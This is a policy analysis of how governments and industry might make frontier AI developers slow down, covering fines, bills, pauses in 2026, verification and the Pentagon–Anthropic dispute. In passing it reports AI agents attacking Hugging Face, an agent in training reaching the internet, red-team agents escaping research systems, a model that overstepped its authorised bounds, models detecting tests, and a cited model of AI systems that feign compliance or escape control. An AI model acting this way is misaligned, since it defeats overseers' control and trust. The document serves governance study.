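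Other proposals rely less on fines. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed outside bodies would assess developers. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, has promoted its own bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an outside evaluator that saw a danger of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge, who could halt the model's release. This would be a real restraint, but the bill would also prevent every other federal agency from stopping a release, and it sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

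Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, and any still unpassed when its term ends in January will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think states may move faster than Congress.

### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's cost to companies cover a different part of the law, its rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that complying would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the price of a typical €170,000 system, and that having the system checked would add another €3,000 to €7,500. A company without a quality management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

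Using figures from the same Commission study, the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, predicted that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It estimated that a business with €10 million in turnover would pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. The study's researchers objected that such totals include work many companies would do anyway. Both estimates predate ChatGPT and offer little information about companies that train frontier models.

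For a large developer, the paperwork is probably cheap. If a company employed 200 people on compliance at $1 million each, a generous guess, it would spend $200 million a year, or 0.3 percent of $65 billion. Much of that would not be new spending, because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the California Legislature observed in SB 53. If testing revealed a problem that took months to fix, the delay would cost far more.

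California's SB 53 spares most small developers, since training a model with 10²⁶ operations probably costs at least tens of millions of dollars. A developer that trains such a model but has less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a basic report on each model and report critical incidents. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state has little means of enforcing those duties. RAISE Act 2.0 would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, which would bring in well-funded companies that have little to sell yet.

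The EU's basic duties also apply to much smaller models, starting with those trained with roughly 10²³ operations under the Commission's guidance. Developers that release their models openly are exempt from some of the paperwork. A company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

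The maximum EU fine, which for OpenAI would equal two days' revenue, could still ruin a small developer. For any company with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, because that is more than 3 percent of its turnover. For a company with €20 million in turnover, €15 million is three-quarters of a year's sales. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine a company that size so heavily.

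### How companies answered earlier demands

Italy's data protection authority began with one of its stronger measures. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing a recent leak and the lack of age checks or a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, offer ways to correct or delete false information about them, and ask new users their age. It had until the end of May to submit a plan for stronger age checks.

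OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, and the authority welcomed the changes. The demand was specific, OpenAI could meet it within weeks, and relief followed promptly. OpenAI changed its notices and settings but did not have to make the model less capable. This is good evidence that a developer will accept minor obligations to keep a market, but much weaker evidence about whether it would give up a major capability.

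The authority still fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, after the company had complied. The fine covered the original breaches and others, though the authority said it had taken OpenAI's cooperation into account. OpenAI said it would appeal, and that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A company watching this case might expect compliance to restore its access to a market but not to protect it from a later fine.

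In London in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company stayed, and in 2025 it signed the Code of Practice. The episode is weak evidence about how developers respond to binding law, because the Act was still a draft when Altman spoke and OpenAI was lobbying to change it. A company risks little by threatening to leave at that stage and may win concessions.

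Meta refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google also had complaints but signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Refusing had few consequences for Meta, which still had to obey the Act and show in some other way that it did. The Commission warned only that companies that did not sign might face closer scrutiny.

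Meta had already responded differently. In July 2024 it said the EU's rules were too unpredictable for it to release its coming multimodal models there, which handle images and sound as well as text. Europeans went without the models, but Meta kept developing them and offering them elsewhere. A regulator that controls one market can keep a product out of it, but the developer may still build the capability and sell it in other markets.

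## Whether a developer can hold back while its rivals continue

A developer that holds back a model bears a direct cost, which it would bear even without rivals: it delays sales, leaves chips idle, and has its engineers spend time on security instead of new products. It also bears a competitive cost, because it falls behind companies that carry on. If every company had to hold back together, each would still bear the direct cost, but most of the competitive cost would disappear.

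*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that each AI company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. A company that stopped alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

Suppose two developers can each either pace their work or race, with payoffs based on invented numbers. Pacing costs a developer 10. A developer that paces while the other races also loses customers and investment worth 40 to its rival. If either races, both face an expected loss of 30 from a serious accident. The table shows the result for one developer.

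| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | −10 | −80 |
| Developer races | +10 | −30 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet each loses 30 if both race and only 10 if both pace. A fine for racing could make both pace, but the size needed depends on whether they trust each other to obey. A developer that expects its rival to pace will pace too if the fine is more than 20, but one that expects its rival to race will pace only if the fine is more than 50.

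### Anthropic's promise to stop alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause the development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them, whether or not its rivals paused too. A new version of the policy dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

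That reasoning is hard to fault for one company, but every company can use it. In a close race, no company has a significant lead, so none has to stop. Anthropic later said it would slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, calls this a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will refuse.

### Slowing everyone down together

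Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that developers can slow down if their rivals have to do so too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

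Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thinks today's models can, and that an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which Anthropic agreed to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements would be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work while preserving their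 commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

Within hours, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown. Their support is weak evidence that they would accept a limit, since a company loses nothing by agreeing that everyone should slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* also reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release what they developed. An agreement to withhold releases would keep new capabilities from the public but not from the companies.

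By November Amodei was asking Congress for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own that exempts safety work.

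The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these waits would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results for two milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

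The later milestone moves further because each new model is subject to the wait, and the delays add up. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. They also generously assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

OpenAI responded to Amodei's November essay by proposing a different kind of limit. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. A developer could obey such a limit for some time without slowing down, because the limit would apply only once its systems had passed human ability by the chosen amount.

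### What the White House accord binds

The closest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

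The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The reported commitments concern how a company supervises itself. They do not limit the size of a training run, the pace of research or the release of a model, so a company could keep them all and still race its rivals. The accord also does not cover developers that did not sign, including all the Chinese ones.

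An accord like this would add no fine in the two-developer example. It could help a little by making each company more confident that the others were being careful, but confidence alone can't make pacing the better choice when a developer gains 10 by racing against a rival that paces.

### The fear of losing the lead

Trump has rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins." On this view, a slowdown would put the whole country at a competitive disadvantage. Requiring every American company to slow down would protect each of them from the others, but not from China.

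China's reaction gave Trump little reason to reconsider. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Each government could therefore think a slowdown would help the other win.

ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example suggests that a company can hold back a model without waiting for its rivals. But Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so a delay hurts it less than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic.

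Some smaller companies fear regulation more than the race between developers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post hostile to Amodei's plan, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up. He argues that the largest developers can afford many lawyers and would write rules that keep newcomers out. He also thinks Amodei says too little about who would control the officials with the power to stop a model. The first complaint has less force against a waiting period that applies only to frontier models, since most start-ups don't train any.

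### The case for an enforced halt

Some researchers think pacing would fail even if it bound every American company, because the delay would be too short. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the strongest position, arguing in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. In their view, a careful developer would gain nothing by building it first, and only an international ban that governments enforced everywhere would be enough.

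The campaign group PauseAI also wants a treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the group as saying that China would have to sign too. PauseAI expects China to want such a treaty if it guaranteed that other countries would stop and included a way to enforce this.

Lifland's position is close to theirs but includes a fallback. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would want the United States to resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. So he too accepts that a country can hold back for only so long if its rival won't.

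Much of Lifland's disagreement with Amodei is about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks it will take many years, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. A one-year lead could allow a six-month delay, but not a ten-year one.

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He also accepts that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead. Unless China slowed down too, an extra year or two would therefore use up the whole lead and could last twice as long as the lead itself.

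Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. That objection applies to a pause by one side. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If so, he and treaty supporters disagree mainly about what is politically possible. If not, he must think that the benefits of AI and the chance of building it safely outweigh the danger even when nobody else is racing.

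### How much ground a stop would lose

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index, which can be used to estimate roughly how far a developer would fall behind by holding back. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. By its figures, the median model to reach first place stays there for seven weeks, and the best open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the frontier.

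If a developer at the frontier stopped completely while its rivals kept to the trend, it would forgo about 15 points for each year of the stop:

| Length of a full stop | Points forgone | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.6 | |
| 6 weeks | 1.7 | |
| 7 weeks | 2.0 | Median time in first place |
| 4 months | 5.0 | Distance to the best open models |
| 6 months | 7.5 | |

GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, were 17 points apart. A two-week stop would be hard to notice. A six-month stop would put the developer behind by nearly half that gap, and about 2.5 points behind models its customers could download for free.

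These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The developer would otherwise have improved at the same rate as the frontier.
- Its rivals neither speed up nor slow down because it has stopped.
- It restarts at full speed but does not catch up.
- Progress continues at 15 points a year.

Some of these assumptions probably make the loss from stopping look too large. A developer that stops can study what its rivals publish in the meantime, and it may return with better security and more reliable models. But recursive self-improvement could make the loss much larger. If progress doubled to 30 points a year, a developer that stopped for six months would forgo 15 points.

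A company that falls behind on the index also doesn't necessarily lose revenue. It can trail by two points and keep its customers because its model is cheaper or switching is inconvenient. Meta and xAI have both stayed in business without leading the field.

Falling behind is more dangerous for a company that has promised to spend heavily. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. That is about eight years of revenue at Anthropic's July rate of $65 billion a year. If we assume, for illustration, that the payments were spread evenly over five years, they would come to $103 billion a year, and Anthropic would have to keep growing just to pay its suppliers. A long stop that ended its growth could push it past its survival limit, even if it could easily afford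 the stop itself.

A limit that bound all American developers would protect Anthropic's market share, but Anthropic would still owe payments under its contracts. Legislators who want developers to survive a long delay would have to consider those contracts as well as competition.

### How long the American lead would last

Trump's objection depends on how fast Chinese developers would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, then adds two months because American companies often wait a while before releasing their best models. The four-month figure for open models suggests a smaller gap, since many of the best open models are now Chinese. That difference may arise because the averages cover different periods or models.

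According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers benefit from being behind. They can train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and buy older training data cheaply. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months.

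So a slowdown in the United States would also slow China somewhat, though the effect depends on what American developers stop doing. If they kept building models but released them six months later, Chinese developers would also get their material six months later, and the gap might hardly change. But delaying release would not restrain development, so capabilities would keep growing inside the American companies.

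Limits on computing power would reduce the lead more. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and if capability rises by the same amount with each doubling, each adds 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months to the lead. American developers that gave up half their computing power would keep an eightfold advantage, or 9.75 months. Subtracting 6.5 months for distillation would leave a lead of 3.25 months, half of what it was. Giving up three-quarters of their computing power would eliminate the lead. This calculation assumes that distillation stays equally useful and that China gets no more chips.

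In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the US advantage over China in computing power at nine to one and thinks the United States has room to slow down. As AI improves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and workers, so he considers chips a better measure of its strength than a research lead of a few months. He takes seriously the possibility that China might pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart, or that controls on chip sales might fail.

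Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary safety rules would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. This is a rough guess, and it covers modest demands such as testing, not a long pause.

Better estimates may not persuade governments. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in tests, but many Americans still fear that China has some hidden advantage. If no lead ever feels safe, the need to get ahead first will always be a reason not to slow down.

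American controls on selling advanced chips to China are denial, since they come with no demand that China could meet to end them. Anthropic supports them as a way to preserve the democracies' lead, and Amodei wants the largest lead possible because it gives American companies more room to slow down. The United States could turn the controls into compellence by offering to relax them if China accepted limits on its own models. But relaxing them would shrink the lead and leave American companies less room to slow down, so the offer would make sense only if China kept to the limits.

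### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. These pauses are the best available tests of what a developer loses by holding back, although neither company stopped entirely.

| Developer and time | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Mythos | About four months | Other models stayed on sale |
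| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs, other research, products |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and internal tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Sales of released models |
| OpenAI, October | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced in September | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
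| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects, sales of released models |

In the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that it would first collect more evidence of the models' alignment from smaller runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that other research and product work continued. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it has not given a figure for the cost.

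The September pause was broader. It began after an agent in a training run gained limited access to the internet, and it ended on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which it then fixed. By the estimate above, a complete 11-day stop would forgo less than half a point on Epoch's index.

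OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is a clearer case of restraint than the training pauses because OpenAI held back a product that was nearly ready to sell. But customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, so the company gave up only an improvement and kept its main source of income.

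Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

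Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". Lifland's model suggests that it will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Even a one-week delay in those capabilities would be a small fraction of the six weeks in the headlines.

### What happened to revenue and rivals

Neither company seems to have lost revenue overall. OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly rose from over $40 billion in mid-August to nearly $70 billion in late September, a period that included its second pause. But OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra during that time, so the growth is weak evidence about how much revenue the pauses cost.

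Anthropic grew quickly while it was holding back Mythos. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." In June the US government also took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic did not choose that interruption, so it is a better test of survival than the company's own pauses. Its annualized revenue still passed $65 billion by the end of July.

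Investors also seem to have accepted the pretraining delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic disclosed the delay in its IPO filing on 26 October and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of Amodei's second essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not have contributed to the rise.

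Rivals kept releasing models throughout. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, and the model ranked first on another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's pause can't have caused that, because Anthropic must have trained the model earlier. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last ranks first in an Artificial Analysis index of coding agents. Google had probably begun work on those models well before Anthropic's delay. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, it will lose them in 2027, when its next model arrives late.

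The companies also chose when to pause and what to stop. A developer is more likely to stop when it has just released a strong model, when its systems need repairs anyway, or when regulators are watching. The pauses it chooses will therefore tend to be the ones that set it back least, just as the sanctions governments impose tend to fall on the targets least likely to yield. OpenAI had to secure its systems after its agents escaped, so some of the setback would have happened even if it had kept training.

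Outsiders can't confirm how much Anthropic gave up either. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. The author still believes the schedule changed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

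The pauses show that a large developer can stop some of its training for a few weeks, or keep a model off the market for a few months, and remain in business. The estimate from Epoch's index suggests that the danger to a developer that stops completely grows after about four months, when downloadable models would catch up with it. No frontier developer has stopped for that long, and none has had to obey a limit that also bound its rivals.

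## Whether restraint can be checked and relief promised

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that it delayed training its next model. That may not matter much for a voluntary pause, but a government that punishes developers for breaking a limit has to know which ones broke it. It also has to know when a developer has complied, or it can't safely lift the pressure. Iraq had trouble proving that it had destroyed its weapons because it had also destroyed the records that could have shown this.

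### What an inspector would have to see

The evidence an inspector needs depends on what the developer has agreed to limit.

| Limit on | What the inspector would have to see | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Which chips the developer controls and what each cluster of them is running | Undeclared chips |
| Research | Code, experiment records and the work AI agents are doing | Experiments that need only a few chips |
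| Internal use | Which models staff and agents are using, for what tasks and with what permissions | Models that outsiders have never seen |
| Release | Who can use the model, and whether it is the one that evaluators tested | Private access for selected customers |

A release is the easiest to check, because anyone can try to buy the product. Large training runs are also hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 can manage in training.

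Research needs far less computing power than California's threshold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the technical advances behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half of those advances took less computing power than eight H100s provide, or around 10²¹ operations in total, which is a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight H100s.

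But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheater will often need a big cluster eventually. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for large training runs and look for undeclared methods. This would stop cheaters from using secret discoveries in monitored data centres, but not in hidden ones.

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 possible methods of checking limits on research. He has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for finding secret projects. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing could become less useful as AI systems take over research, because a secret project would need fewer people who might report it.

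For known developers, Scher prefers software that automatically reviews their code and monitors how they use their models. Monitoring internal use would have to cover nearly all of a developer's chips, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Users or the models might also disguise forbidden work. Inspectors could test models for unexplained improvements, but some models can detect tests, so Scher would treat a surprising result only as a reason to investigate.

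Scher is writing about an agreement between governments that distrust one another. A national regulator dealing with a known company has an easier job because it can station inspectors inside the company, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every American plant since 1978. Even so, limits on large training runs and releases are much easier to check than limits on research, which is a good reason to start with them.

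### When heavier penalties encourage hiding

Inspectors will sometimes accuse a developer that has done nothing wrong. Suppose software reviews 1,000 permitted experiments a month and wrongly flags 1 percent of them. The developer would face ten false accusations, and if each one brought a heavy fine, it might prefer to hide its experiments.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a similar problem mathematically. It models AI systems, which spread when people deploy them, rather than companies, so only the structure of its argument applies here. An AI system can benefit people, ignore them, merely appear to help or escape their control. People penalise the systems they think are ignoring them, but they misjudge 10 percent of cases.

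In Lo and Zhao's worked example, a penalty of 0.3 means a penalised system loses 30 percent of its growth. Systems that really comply grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Below that range, systems that ignore people grow faster. Above it, mistaken penalties slow compliant systems so much that systems that only pretend to comply grow faster.

A company could face the same kind of choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying costs a developer 30 and carries a 10 percent chance of wrongful punishment, while openly refusing carries a 90 percent chance of punishment. Hiding costs 45, and inspectors never discover it. If the punishment is *S*, the developer expects to lose:

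- 30 + 0.1*S* by complying
- 0.9*S* by refusing openly
- 45 by hiding

The developer loses least by complying only when the punishment, *S*, is between 37.5 and 150. If the punishment were 200, the developer would hide, because it would expect to lose 50 by complying, which is more than it would expect to lose by hiding.

The upper limit depends on the assumption that inspectors never catch a developer that hides. If they caught 5 percent of hidden violations, the limit would rise to 300. At 10 percent, it would disappear, because hiding would then carry the same risk of punishment as complying and still cost more. So heavy penalties encourage hiding only when inspectors punish honest developers more often than they catch dishonest ones. A regulator in that position should improve its inspections before it raises its fines. It could also have a person check every automated accusation before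 it imposes a penalty.

### Why a developer might doubt the promise

The assurance dilemma also applies to developers, because a regulator's wide powers to search and punish make its threats more credible but its promises to stop less so.

Honest disclosure can lead to new charges. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests for similar break-ins. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three, and later a fourth. A safety regulator should want companies to make such searches, but Anthropic then had to answer the EU's questions about what it had found, while a company that hadn't looked would have had less to explain.

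A regulator could promise not to fine a developer for faults it reports and repairs quickly. That promise would not bind other regulators, prosecutors or people who sue the developer, unless a law limited how they could use the report.

Demands may also grow for good reasons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a capable model, so any fixed limit on training becomes weaker over time. If algorithms became twice as efficient in a year, a regulator would have to cut a limit of 10²⁶ operations to 5 × 10²⁵ to hold capabilities steady. A developer that had accepted the original limit might reasonably feel cheated. The regulator could reduce that risk by publishing the rule for future cuts before the developer agrees to the first limit.

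A developer may have to satisfy several authorities that want different things. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department was restricting two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking capabilities, while the Defense Department was punishing the company for putting too many limits on how its models could be used.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies in July 2025, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

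On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept. ASIS International's *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic* reports that he threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a term officials usually reserve for America's adversaries, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that the government cannot do without a company that the first treats as too dangerous to buy from.

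Neither side had assurance about what the other would do with Claude. Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the military would not use it for the two purposes, and the talks broke down over this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. The department worried that Anthropic might change Claude or make it stop working during an operation.

Amodei refused on 26 February. Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* quotes his offer to help the department move smoothly to another supplier. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, Anthropic received notice on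 4 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California rejected one designation and found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The majority found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

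The Washington court also held that the government did not have to show bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges thought it reasonable to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's earlier refusals of some government requests. The court counted those refusals even though Anthropic had since resolved the problem, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

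On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label remains in force until the court acts.

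The dispute is a poor test of gradual pressure because Hegseth issued an ultimatum. But it shows a developer refusing a demand it could have met and probably survived. The contract was worth at most about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in July. The label cost more, because it also stops military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed the figure. The company still completed its very large share sale in November.

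Anthropic may have refused because it cared about the two limits, because it expected more demands if it gave in, or both. It had already loosened its terms once, and "any lawful use" would permit more whenever the law did. The public record doesn't show which of these motives it had.

Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The department has a strong reply about its own contract, since a customer can refuse a product with limits it doesn't want. But its case for the label also relied on Claude's refusals and Anthropic's power to retrain the model, both of which a safety regulator might require. A developer that restrains its models to satisfy one part of the government therefore has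 some reason to fear punishment from another.

### A schedule for halting one training run

A regulator could make its promise easier to believe by publishing every step in advance, including how the pressure would end. The following hypothetical schedule assumes a law that requires developers to keep AI agents in training off the open internet, and a regulator that suspects agents in one large run have got out.

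| Step | Trigger | Evidence | Deadline | Appeal | Condition for relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, day 0 | Network records or a whistleblower suggest an escape | The regulator shows the developer what it has | Answer within 3 days | A senior inspector reviews disputed facts | The records prove wrong, or the developer has closed the route |
| Repair order, day 3 | The developer doesn't answer, or an inspector confirms the escape | The inspector's written findings | Close the route within 7 days | A technical panel rules within 2 days | An outside evaluator finds no way out |
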